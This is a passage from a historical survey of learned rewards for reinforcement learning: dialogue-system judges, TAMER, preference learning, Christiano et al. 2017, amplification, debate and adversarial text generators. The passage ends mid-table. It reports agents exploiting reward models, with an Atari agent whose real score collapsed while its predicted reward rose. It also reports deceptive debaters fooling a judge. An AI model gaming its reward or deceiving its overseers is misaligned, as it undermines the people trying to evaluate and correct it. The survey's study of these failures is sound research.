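Reinforcement learning needs many conversations, and human callers are slow and expensive, so researchers wrote programs to play the caller. Walker describes an early example from 1997, in which Levin and colleagues trained a travel-planning system with a simulated user that exchanged representations of meaning with it instead of speech. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) describes a later simulated user that draws a goal at random, such as getting the telephone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of Cambridge, and pursues it turn by turn. An error generator corrupts some of its messages as a speech recogniser would.

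A simulated user replaces the person who talks to the system. It determines what happens after each of the system's actions, which the ELVIS equation represents as the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), but it need not evaluate the conversation. The reward usually comes from a fixed rule, which is easy to apply because the program drew the user's goal itself and can check whether the system met it. Training with a simulated user and a fixed rule is no more AI feedback than training a chess program against another chess program, where the rules of chess decide who won. A simulated judge provides the reward by evaluating the conversation, and it can do this whether the caller is a program or a person.

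Simulated callers also behave differently from real ones. When Su and colleagues compared the two, most failed simulated conversations had reached the 30-turn limit. Real people hung up as soon as they lost patience, so their failed calls varied in length.

### A judge trained on simulated calls

Once a system is in public use, its operators don't know what each caller wants, so they can't apply the rule that checks success against the goal. Asking callers is not much better, since many hang up as soon as they have their answer. The dialogue group at the University of Cambridge found that even paid testers deviated from their assigned task at least 20% of the time, for instance by forgetting to ask for an address and then reporting success. The group had therefore trained only on calls in which the rule and the caller agreed.

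Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, trained a neural network to reach the rule's verdict without knowing the goal. Their system gave information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge. Simulated users first held thousands of conversations with it, and the rule labelled each one a success or a failure. The total reward for a conversation of *N* turns was:

R = 20 × success − N

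Here success is 1 or 0. A successful call of seven turns therefore earns 13, and a failed one of the same length −7.

The network predicted the label from the log alone. It was recurrent, meaning that it processed the conversation one turn at a time and kept a running summary. At each turn it received 617 numbers, which encoded the most likely meaning of the caller's last utterance, the system's current beliefs about what the caller wanted, the system's own action and the turn number. The researchers chose these inputs by considering what a person would need to rate a conversation's success from its transcript. At the end of the conversation the network output a probability of success, and the researchers counted anything above one half as a success.

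After training on 18,000 simulated conversations, the network labelled more than 93% of new ones correctly. One test set had roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would have been right only about half the time. Networks trained on only 1,000 conversations did somewhat worse but were still usable.

The researchers then used the network's output as the reward while training policies on live conversations with paid callers, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained other policies with the old method, which used only calls on which the rule and the caller agreed. Each policy learned from 500 calls. The researchers could use every call with the network, but with the old method they had to collect about 850 to get 500, discarding roughly four in ten.

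In 600 further calls with learning switched off, people rated the quality of the network-trained policies at 3.94 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.77 for those trained with the old method. They reported success in 89.5% of calls, against 84.9%. Both gaps are about one and a half times their standard error, so they could well be due to chance. The results strongly support Su and colleagues' more cautious conclusion that the network-trained policies were at least as good as the others.

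No person rated the conversations this network learned from. A program played the caller and a rule supplied the labels. The network was then used to judge conversations with real callers, which is unusual because its purpose stayed the same and only the callers changed. Su and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, because simulated users state everything they want, so for them completing the task is the same as getting everything they asked for. A network that learns to recognise whether callers got what they asked for can also judge conversations with real callers, whose goals nobody knows.

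The network replaced the callers' opinions that had partly determined every reward under the old method, so training no longer used any opinions. But the reward measured less than it had in ELVIS. The network predicted only whether the caller got the information, so a tedious call that eventually produced the right telephone number lost points only for its length.

### Asking people only when the model is unsure

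A simulator takes a lot of work to build and only roughly resembles real callers. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) avoided using one by training the reward model and the policy at the same time, on the same calls.

Their judge was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. The uncertainty is greatest for conversations unlike any that it has labels for. Since a Gaussian process needs inputs of a fixed size, a separate network first condensed each conversation into 64 numbers. That network was trained, without any ratings, to reconstruct the logs of 8,565 earlier conversations from such summaries.

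After each call, the judge estimated the probability that the caller would report success. If the estimate was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer became both the reward and a new training example for the judge. Outside that range, the judge's prediction was the reward. At the start, the range covered all probabilities, so the system asked every caller. The range narrowed over the first 50 calls.

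Three training runs had 850 calls each, or 2,550 in total. The system asked for the caller's opinion in 454 of them, and in the other 2,096 the reward came from the judge alone.

The policies did better when trained with this judge than when trained directly on callers' answers. Over the last 350 calls of each run, callers reported success 90.9% of the time with the judge and 87.1% without it, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues attributed it to careless answers. The judge allows for error in each answer and weighs it against the answers for similar calls, whereas training directly on the answers treats them all as correct.

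The judge agreed with callers on about 95% of the 2,096 calls that it decided alone, but labeling every call a success would have given about 90% agreement, because callers counted that share as successes. The judge identified only 52% of the 204 calls that callers considered failures. The other hundred or so earned the full reward for success, although the caller may have been wrong about some of them.

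Of the dialogue systems discussed here, this one comes closest to the RLHF loop. The judge learned from people's verdicts on the current policy's own conversations, and people kept supplying new verdicts as the policy changed. However, each label was a single yes-or-no answer, not a comparison. Su and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Sugiyama and two co-authors in which users ranked pairs of dialogues. They accept that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but they considered the method too expensive to use on a large scale.

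### Experts in place of callers

Other researchers avoided the problem of careless callers by using ratings from experts. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, had experts score each recorded dialogue, then used algorithms to divide the score among the states the dialogue had passed through. The system could then receive a reward at every step while running. A year later, in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, they reported that such step-by-step rewards produced better policies than a single reward at the end, though only in simulated dialogues.

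The three researchers also worked on the problem that had kept ELVIS dependent on its callers. Task completion strongly affects how people rate a call, but a running system can't calculate it. *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference* describes a way to use a set of scored dialogues in which completion is known exactly. Su and colleagues noted in 2015 that none of this work trained a policy with real users.

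Another line of research replaced satisfaction with "interaction quality", a rating that experts give to a recorded call. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, used 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus information line for the public in Pittsburgh. Three experts had rated each call turn by turn on a scale from 1 to 5, and the middle of the three ratings became the label. A network learned to predict it from signs of how smoothly the call was going, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the system had repeated a question. For a call of *T* turns with a final predicted quality of *q*, the reward was:

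R = 5(q − 1) − T

An eight-turn call with a quality of 4 earns a reward of 7. A call of top quality earns 20 minus its number of turns, the same reward a successful call earned in the earlier Cambridge work.

The network was fitted to bus calls, but none of its inputs is specific to buses, so Ultes could use it to reward policies in other domains. These policies helped simulated users find laptops, and restaurants and hotels in two cities. With no recognition errors, they completed 98% of tasks on average, the same as policies rewarded for task completion. With 30% errors, they completed 82%, against 83%. Their estimated quality was mostly higher, but the estimates came from the same network that had supplied the reward. A 2017 experiment by Ultes and others, with an older estimator, is better evidence on quality because it included real users.

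How well a quality estimator works in a new domain seems to depend on its inputs. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, trained an estimator on the words of the Let's Go calls instead of on technical signs. On a difficult version of the bus task, policies rewarded by this estimator completed 97% of tasks, compared with 81% for policies rewarded for task completion. In a preliminary trial on Cambridge restaurants, they completed only 44%, compared with 99%. A speech recogniser's low confidence is a bad sign in any conversation, but a network trained only on the words of bus calls has little basis for judging conversations about restaurants.

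### What the policies could say

By 2000, a dialogue system had learned by reinforcement from a reward computed by a fitted model. By 2015, a learned model had determined every reward in a live training run without requesting any human ratings. The largest difference from RLAIF is in what the policies produced.

None of these dialogue systems generated free text. ELVIS picked from eight strategies across its three kinds of choice, and the rest of its behavior was fixed. The Cambridge policies chose from 20 possible actions, such as asking for a price range or confirming a part of town, and templates turned the chosen action into a sentence. Most of the judges took logs of actions, beliefs and confidence scores as input rather than the sentences themselves. They also couldn't take a standard written in words. The question about finding all the information was put to callers, and the judge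 was trained on their answers. Learned judges of free-form conversation came later, with adversarially learned rewards and a system called AutoJudge.

Limiting the policies to a few actions made training practical. A policy with 20 actions can learn from 500 calls, whereas the Reddit summariser, which could write anything, used a million summaries in a run. The limit probably also hid the judges' weaknesses. The Cambridge judge of 2016 rewarded nearly half of the failures that it judged alone, yet its policies still satisfied nine callers in ten. A policy with so few actions is unlikely to find strange behaviour that the judge overrates. A policy that can produce any string of words has far more opportunities to do so, as the garbled summary about the man in San Jose showed.

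## Rewards learned from human judgments, and plans for machines to help judge, 2008–2018

Histories of RLHF mostly follow a different line of research, in which people taught agents to play games and control robots' movements. An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts in it and observes the result. Researchers wanted to know how someone who can't program, and perhaps can't do the task well, could still teach an agent to do it.

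### Training with two keys

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) proposed that the trainer should only watch the agent and react. The trainer sends a positive signal after good behaviour and a negative one after bad behaviour, for instance with two keys on a keyboard. The agent uses these signals to fit a model that predicts the trainer's signal for any action in any situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

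The first test was Tetris. The model was a weighted sum of the changes that a move made in 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. After each signal *h*, the program adjusted every weight:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + α × (h − ĥ) × fᵢ

Here ĥ is the predicted signal, *f*ᵢ is the change in feature *i*, and α is the step size. Suppose the model predicts 0 for a move that adds two holes, and the trainer responds with −1. With an α of 0.1, the weight on holes falls by 0.2, which makes the agent less likely to leave holes. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

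An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the sum of all its future rewards, but a TAMER agent considers only the trainer's next signal, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. In Tetris, for example, a trainer can disapprove as soon as a piece covers a hole, long before the hole leads to a loss.

Reaction time is a problem in faster tasks. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out, the car acts about every 150 milliseconds. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) therefore spreads each signal over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If a key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

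Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. An earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent. From then on, their agents played using only the model's predictions.

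TAMER fits a model to the trainer's judgments but has no separate policy to train. The agent takes the action the model rates highest, so it stops improving once the trainer leaves and the model stops changing. In RLHF, the policy does much of its learning from the reward model's scores after the labellers have gone. Knox and Stone wrote that their algorithm should not count as reinforcement learning.

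They also argued that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, and later work relied heavily on this argument. *Deep TAMER* (2017) supplied some evidence. It used a deep neural network as the model, and nine people trained agents to play a bowling video game. After 15 minutes of training, every agent matched or beat its own trainer's average score. A survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), concludes that the trainer's skill does not limit the agent's. However, the trainers' averages in *Deep TAMER* came from only two games each, so the agents did not have to beat experienced players.

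### Ranking whole behaviours

Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, in the same volume of conference proceedings. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots. Nobody could write a reward for a single robot, because the goal concerned the whole swarm's behaviour, and a person could hardly demonstrate the right behaviour with a robot's body. But an expert could watch two behaviours and say which was better.

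Their method repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program fits a score to the rankings, and the robot uses the score to search for a better policy. The program describes a behaviour by grouping the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recording the share of time spent in each. The score is a weighted sum of these shares, with weights chosen so that preferred behaviours score higher by a margin. For example, a cluster of readings typical of a robot stuck against a wall might have a weight of −1, and a cluster typical of free movement might have a weight of 2. A robot that spends 60% of its time stuck and 40% moving would then score 0.2, and one that spends 10% stuck and 90% moving would score 1.7.

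During the search, the robot tries out many policies that the expert never sees and uses the fitted score to choose which one to demonstrate next. Akrour and colleagues describe this as giving the robot "a self-assessment". A cluster that the robot has never visited has a weight of 0, so the score gives it no reason to explore there. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for behaving differently from earlier policies. A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved the choice of which policy to demonstrate, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment.

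The other 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, ranks single actions instead of whole policies. As Akrour and colleagues describe the method, the program tries each possible action in a situation, follows the current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by how these trials turn out. The ranking applies only to that situation and that policy.

### Clips in place of scores

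Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the approach to much harder tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots with dozens of joints and positions to control, and agents that played Atari video games from the screen image. They say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as that of Akrour and his co-authors, but uses neural networks instead of weighted sums and learns from comparisons of short clips instead of whole behaviours.

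Three processes ran side by side, without waiting for one another:

1. The policy acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward predictor learned from all the answers collected so far.

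The predictor assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of those rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person chooses each one. The researchers adjusted this formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. If one clip scores 3 points more than the other, the plain formula gives it a 95% chance of being chosen, and the adjusted formula gives it 91%. However large the difference, the adjusted probability never exceeds 95%. A single careless answer can therefore add at most about 3 to the loss, which has no upper limit under the plain formula.

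They trained three predictors, each on its own random sample of the answers, and used the average of their normalised outputs as the reward. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions differed most. These differences were only a rough measure of what the predictors still had to learn, and in some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

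The contractors who supplied most of the answers read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then usually took three to five seconds per comparison. A year earlier, the Cambridge dialogue group had considered comparisons too expensive to use on a large scale. Short clips made them cheap, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same Atari run cost about $25.

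On the robot tasks, 700 human labels per task brought the agents close to agents trained on the true reward. A four-legged robot in one task did better with human labels than with perfectly accurate ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because one or two seconds of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained by a standard algorithm on the true score rarely overtook another car by chance, so it had little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better.

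The researchers used tasks with a known score only to test the method. For tasks with no score, they labelled the clips themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

They also found that the reward predictor needed fresh labels throughout training. When they collected all the labels at the start, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a more severe case from Ibarz and others, published the same year. An Atari agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed. OpenAI measured this effect, called reward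 over-optimisation, in summaries two years later.

### The program that already knew the score

In many of the 2017 runs, a short program that Christiano and colleagues call a synthetic oracle replaced the human labeller. For each pair of clips, it picked the one that had earned more true reward in the underlying task. If both had earned the same, which was fairly common in games where points are rare, it recorded a tie. The reward predictors learned from these labels exactly as they did from human ones, and the policy learned only from the predictors.

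All three steps of the loop therefore ran without a person in 2017. The oracle made the preference labels from which the reward model learned, as Anthropic's language model did in 2022.

In most other respects the oracle is a weak precedent. It only compared two numbers that the task's designers had defined, so it had learned nothing and made no judgment of its own. It also needed the true reward, and anyone who has that can train on it directly, as the researchers did for comparison. The oracle could not have been used for the backflip, which had no score.

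The oracle was useful for testing the method. Training with human labels can go wrong because comparisons contain too little information or because people make mistakes, and using an oracle that never makes mistakes rules out the second cause. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer oracle labels. That gap gives a rough estimate of the effect of human error and uneven labelling. The oracle also made repeated runs practical. Each robot result with synthetic labels is an average of five runs, while each result with human labels comes from one. The researchers also used only synthetic labels when they removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

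In 2017, researchers used synthetic labels only for tasks they could already score. The Cambridge restaurant system of 2015 had gone further, using automatic labels to train a model to evaluate real calls that no rule could score.

### Acting on predicted approval

All these methods assume that a person can recognise good behaviour. Since at least 2014, Paul Christiano had been working on what to do when a person cannot. That year he described an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A TAMER agent does much the same with a trainer's quick reactions. The machine predicts ratings, while the human supplies examples of them and remains the standard of what is good. Christiano's agent was a thought experiment, and he did not build it.

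Christiano considered several kinds of predictor. One would learn from rated examples, as TAMER's does. Another was a hypothetical system that could give a probability for any sentence in ordinary language. The agent would query it about how the overseer would rate an action, and describing a wiser overseer in the query would be enough to get that overseer's predicted rating instead. This comes close to an instructed judge, eight years before Anthropic trained a chatbot with one. But Christiano's agent would use the answers to choose its actions, not to label training data.

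The main objection is that such an agent can only be as good as its overseer's judgment. In chess, it would play the moves that looked good to the overseer and miss strong moves the overseer did not understand. Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together. Three papers in 2018 proposed ways to do this.

### Breaking a question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a method called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Their example of a task that people cannot judge unaided is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. A person's first impression may be badly wrong, and the results take ten years to arrive. But the person can split the comparison into smaller questions, such as which design costs more or which groups of passengers each one serves badly,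 and then split those questions further.

The method trains an agent, X, to answer questions. A person, H, takes a question, thinks of useful subquestions, gets X's answers to them and combines these into a final answer. X then learns to give that answer without the subquestions. At first X's answers are useless, so it learns only the simple answers that H can give alone. Once X knows those, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. This can continue as long as H and several copies of X together do a little better than X alone.

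H would still have to answer very many questions, so the researchers trained another model, H′, to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers. H′ then produced the answers that X learned from. H′ takes the human's place, but it writes answers for X to imitate instead of judging X's attempts. The researchers suspected that in many important applications, X would instead be trained against a reward function learned from the combined system.

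They tested the method on five artificial problems. In one of them, X receives a list that assigns each of 64 items to another and has to say which item it reaches by following the list from a given item for, say, 12 steps. H can split this into two questions by asking which item comes after six steps, then which comes six steps after that one. A hand-written program acted as H in all five tests. It answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per problem, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. X learned almost as quickly as it did with supervised learning, though each question took about twice as much computation.

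The tests support the claim that training can remain stable when X learns from a system that contains X itself. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they did not test whether people can split up real questions usefully. In the transport example, people would have to contribute value judgments as well as a procedure, such as how much a faster journey for some passengers is worth compared with a higher cost for everyone. The method takes its values from how H makes these judgments.

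### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the judge by giving two agents opposing interests. Both agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent said the most true and useful things. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first points out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known about the passport delay or the express service, but only has to assess the last point in dispute.

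A mathematical example shows how much debate could, in theory, help a judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. More generally, a judge limited to fast calculations could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Without debate, the same judge could only check solutions to problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is smaller. The result assumes perfect debaters, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy.

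Their experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw an image that the judge could not see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debater whose digit it rated more likely won. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater won against each of the nine wrong digits.

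| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar's claim fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The network learned to judge from labelled digits, not from human ratings of debates, and its verdicts were not used to train anything. The debaters were a search program that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The search was good at finding the judge's weak points. When the judge was shown random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely, but the debaters' successful lies were mostly about eights and nines. A debater could easily pass off a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest debater could not reveal the empty space at the top of the 4, where a 9 would have a line. According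 to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier the following year.

Irving and colleagues had tried debate with human judges only in an informal game on a website, in which people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. They expected human time to run short in serious use, so they planned to train a model on people's verdicts, similar to the reward predictors of 2017, and let it judge most of the debates. They argued that the model would not need to be as capable as the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

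### Assistants for the evaluator

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which trained agents help the user evaluate new ones. The user first trains an agent on a task that people can judge without help. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent, the second helps evaluate a third, and so on. The user's judgments still train a reward model, which supplies the reward for training each new agent.

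Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every verdict would take far too long. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop, and the user would judge the novel from these reports. Writing each report is easier than writing a novel, so the user can train the assistants first. As the chain of assistants gets longer, users leave more of the detailed evaluation to agents they have come to trust.

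Leike and colleagues proposed such a chain as a research plan and did not train one. They warn that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the result, the new agent may do anything in that respect, so they suggest having one agent list what to check and another look for omissions. They also warn that small mistakes by an early agent might lead to larger ones later in the chain. Leike and colleagues leave open whether training could instead correct such errors, for example by using several agents or agents trained to look for mistakes.

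### Whether judging is easier than doing

The three proposals share the argument that judging is easier than doing, so people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. But the results eventually become too complicated for people to judge without help from machines. That help should be possible because it consists of smaller tasks, which people can still judge.

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume the first step for many tasks, though not all. They support it with a comparison from computer science, where finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once can take a computer a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Their counterexample is a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

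But a false explanation can be convincing. Irving and colleagues discuss the danger that people will accept whatever fits their beliefs, which would let an agent win by telling judges what they already think. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and identifying the kinds of question that people cannot judge reliably. They leave open whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

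Later tests of debate had mixed results. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people in 2020 and found a problem they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest side could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side had no short way to refute it, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains. This counts against the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Another group found that debate did not significantly help people answer questions about short stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that it did help, in longer debates where the judges could not read the story but could question the debaters.

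Even if judging a task is easier than doing it, a model that can do the task may judge it poorly, as OpenAI's summariser trained by imitation did in 2020. The 2018 argument was also about helping human judges. In each proposal the values still came from a person, even if a model trained on that person's decisions would do most of the work. Constitutional AI later went further by letting a language model decide which of two responses was less harmful.

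No model available in 2018 could have done that task well. Irving and colleagues used images because conversational programs were still far from human performance. Christiano and colleagues expected that imitating how a person splits up realistic questions might require "a high-quality language model".

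## Text generators trained on other models' scores, 2014–2019

Programs could already write any sentence when these proposals appeared, but they wrote poorly. By 2015 researchers were building translators and chatbots by training neural networks to imitate human writing. Given a foreign sentence or the conversation so far, the network learned to predict each word of a human-written translation or reply. During training the network always continues a person's words, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. In conversation, imitation also favours replies that fit almost anywhere. In *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) trained a chatbot on film subtitles and collected a million of its replies, of which 145,575 were "I don't know what you are talking about".

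Reinforcement learning can address both problems, because the network writes whole texts itself and learns from a score for each one, but a good score is hard to find.

### Counting shared words

From about 2015, researchers trained text generators using automatic measures as rewards, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the typical approach. BLEU counts how many words and short phrases in the generator's output also occur in a human-written reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. Like ROUGE, it is a fixed formula, and it needs a reference for every sentence.

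BLEU works fairly well for translation, because a sentence has a limited number of good translations, but a message in a conversation can have many good replies. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, give the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" and the program's is "Nah, let's do something active." Both are sensible, but they have no words in common, so BLEU would give the program's reply a very low score. BLEU also ignores the rest of the conversation. If the first person had instead asked whether the other had heard of any good movies, the program's reply would make no sense but would get the same score.

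Lowe and colleagues compared measures such as BLEU and ROUGE with people's ratings of 616 replies to Twitter conversations. The correlation was 0.07 for a common version of BLEU and 0.15 for ROUGE. Even ROUGE accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's ratings. A chatbot trained to raise its BLEU score would therefore learn little about what people like.

### Rewarding text that passes as human

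An alternative came from image generation. In 2014 Goodfellow and others introduced generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones while a generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The discriminator's gradient indicates how to change each pixel slightly so that the picture looks more real. This doesn't work directly for text, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts.

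Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, solved this problem by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as its reward:

1. The generator first learns by imitating human texts.
2. The discriminator learns from equal numbers of human and generated texts to estimate the probability that a text is human.
3. The generator writes new texts, and the reward for each is the discriminator's estimate. To find out which words helped, the program stops after each word, has the generator finish the text several times at random, and averages the rewards of the finished versions.
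4. The discriminator trains again on the generator's latest texts, and the process returns to the third step.

Suppose the generator is writing a poem and has reached "the old". If it adds "pond", the finished poems might score 0.6 on average, and if it adds "percent", they might score 0.2. Training then makes "pond" more likely after "the old".

In an artificial test, Yu and colleagues used a network with random weights as the source of the "real" sequences, so they could calculate exactly how plausible each generated sequence was. Training on the discriminator's reward gave better results than training on BLEU, which gave better results than imitation. They also trained generators on 16,394 classical Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts whether each of 60 poems was by a person or a machine. The experts attributed 54% of the SeqGAN poems to people, compared with 42% of those from a generator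 trained by imitation and 60% of the real ones.

Training was stable only if the discriminator was updated often enough as the generator changed. When the generator trained for many steps against an unchanged discriminator, the reward gradually became misleading. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem with reward predictors that received no new labels.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, applied the method to conversation, again with film subtitles. Their discriminator received both the conversation and the reply. At first, training collapsed after a few hours. Once the generator got slightly worse, the discriminator correctly classified nearly all its replies as machine-made, so every reply earned a low reward and the rewards provided no signal for improvement. The researchers fixed this by alternating adversarial training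 with ordinary imitation of human replies. Like the drift penalty in RLHF, this kept the generator close to a known kind of text.

People then compared the chatbot's replies with those of an earlier system designed to avoid dull answers. They preferred the new chatbot's reply 62% of the time and the earlier system's 18%; the rest were ties. For three-turn conversations between two copies of the same chatbot, the figures were 72% and 10%. When the researchers tried the method on translation, they saw no clear improvement.

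### What a discriminator measures

A discriminator takes its standard from human-written texts, so no person rates the generator's output. Its training texts need no hand labelling, because the developer knows where each one came from. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore used a discriminator to choose among chatbots, noting that a model of human ratings would need a lot of labelling. Spector and Alpern had similarly based their jazz critic's standard on Charlie Parker's melodies, but a text discriminator also trains on the generator's own attempts.

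The best possible discriminator, trained on equal numbers of human and generated texts, would give a text this score:

D = p(human) / [p(human) + p(generator)]

The two terms are the probability that a person would write that text in the given context and the probability that the generator would. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 2% of people's replies to some question and 15% of the generator's. That reply scores 0.02 / 0.17, or about 0.12. A more specific reply that makes up 2% of people's replies and 1% of the generator's scores 0.67. The method reduces dull replies because it penalises whatever the generator writes more often than people do.

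The formula does not measure whether a reply is true, kind or useful. Characters in films lie and insult each other, and a generator would match its training data by doing so equally often. The formula also penalises text that is better than what people usually write. People preferred OpenAI's RLHF summaries to human-written ones, but a good discriminator would have treated the qualities they preferred as signs of machine writing.

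A discriminator can be misleading even as a test of whether text looks human. Li, Monroe and colleagues evaluated their chatbots with a separately trained network, which they describe as "a machine evaluator in place of the human evaluator". Replies from their best chatbot passed as human about 10% of the time. Replies from an ordinary imitative chatbot passed 37% of the time when it picked each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, although some were incoherent or ungrammatical, such as "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Random choice probably removed the repetitive phrasing by which the network recognised machine text. The researchers therefore added a second test, in which another network tried to tell the chatbot's replies from human lines taken from unrelated conversations. It succeeded 95% of the time for their best chatbot and only 68% for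 the one that chose words at random.

A discriminator can be trained with the same loss as a reward model. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) describes a discriminator that scores a human reply and a machine reply to the same conversation and is trained to minimise −log σ(h(human) − h(machine)), where *h* is the score. This is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, with the human reply always treated as the one people prefer.

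### Translators that check each other

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, got a reward from the fact that translation works in both directions. Their system had an English-to-French translator, a French-to-English translator and a language model for each language. Starting from an English sentence *s*, the first translator produces a French sentence *m*, which receives two scores. The French language model measures how natural *m* is as French, and the second translator measures how easily the original can be recovered from it:

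reward = α log P(*m* as French) + (1 − α) log P(*s* recovered from *m*)

Training adjusts the first translator to raise this reward and the second to recover *s* more accurately. The system then does the same in the other direction, starting from a French sentence. No person has to translate or rate anything in this loop, so the system can learn from ordinary text in either language. It still needs a starting point, so Xia and colleagues first trained both translators on human translations, then mixed in fewer and fewer of these as training went on.

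The results, in BLEU points, were:

| Human translations used | Training | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million sentence pairs | Imitation only | 29.9 | 27.5 |
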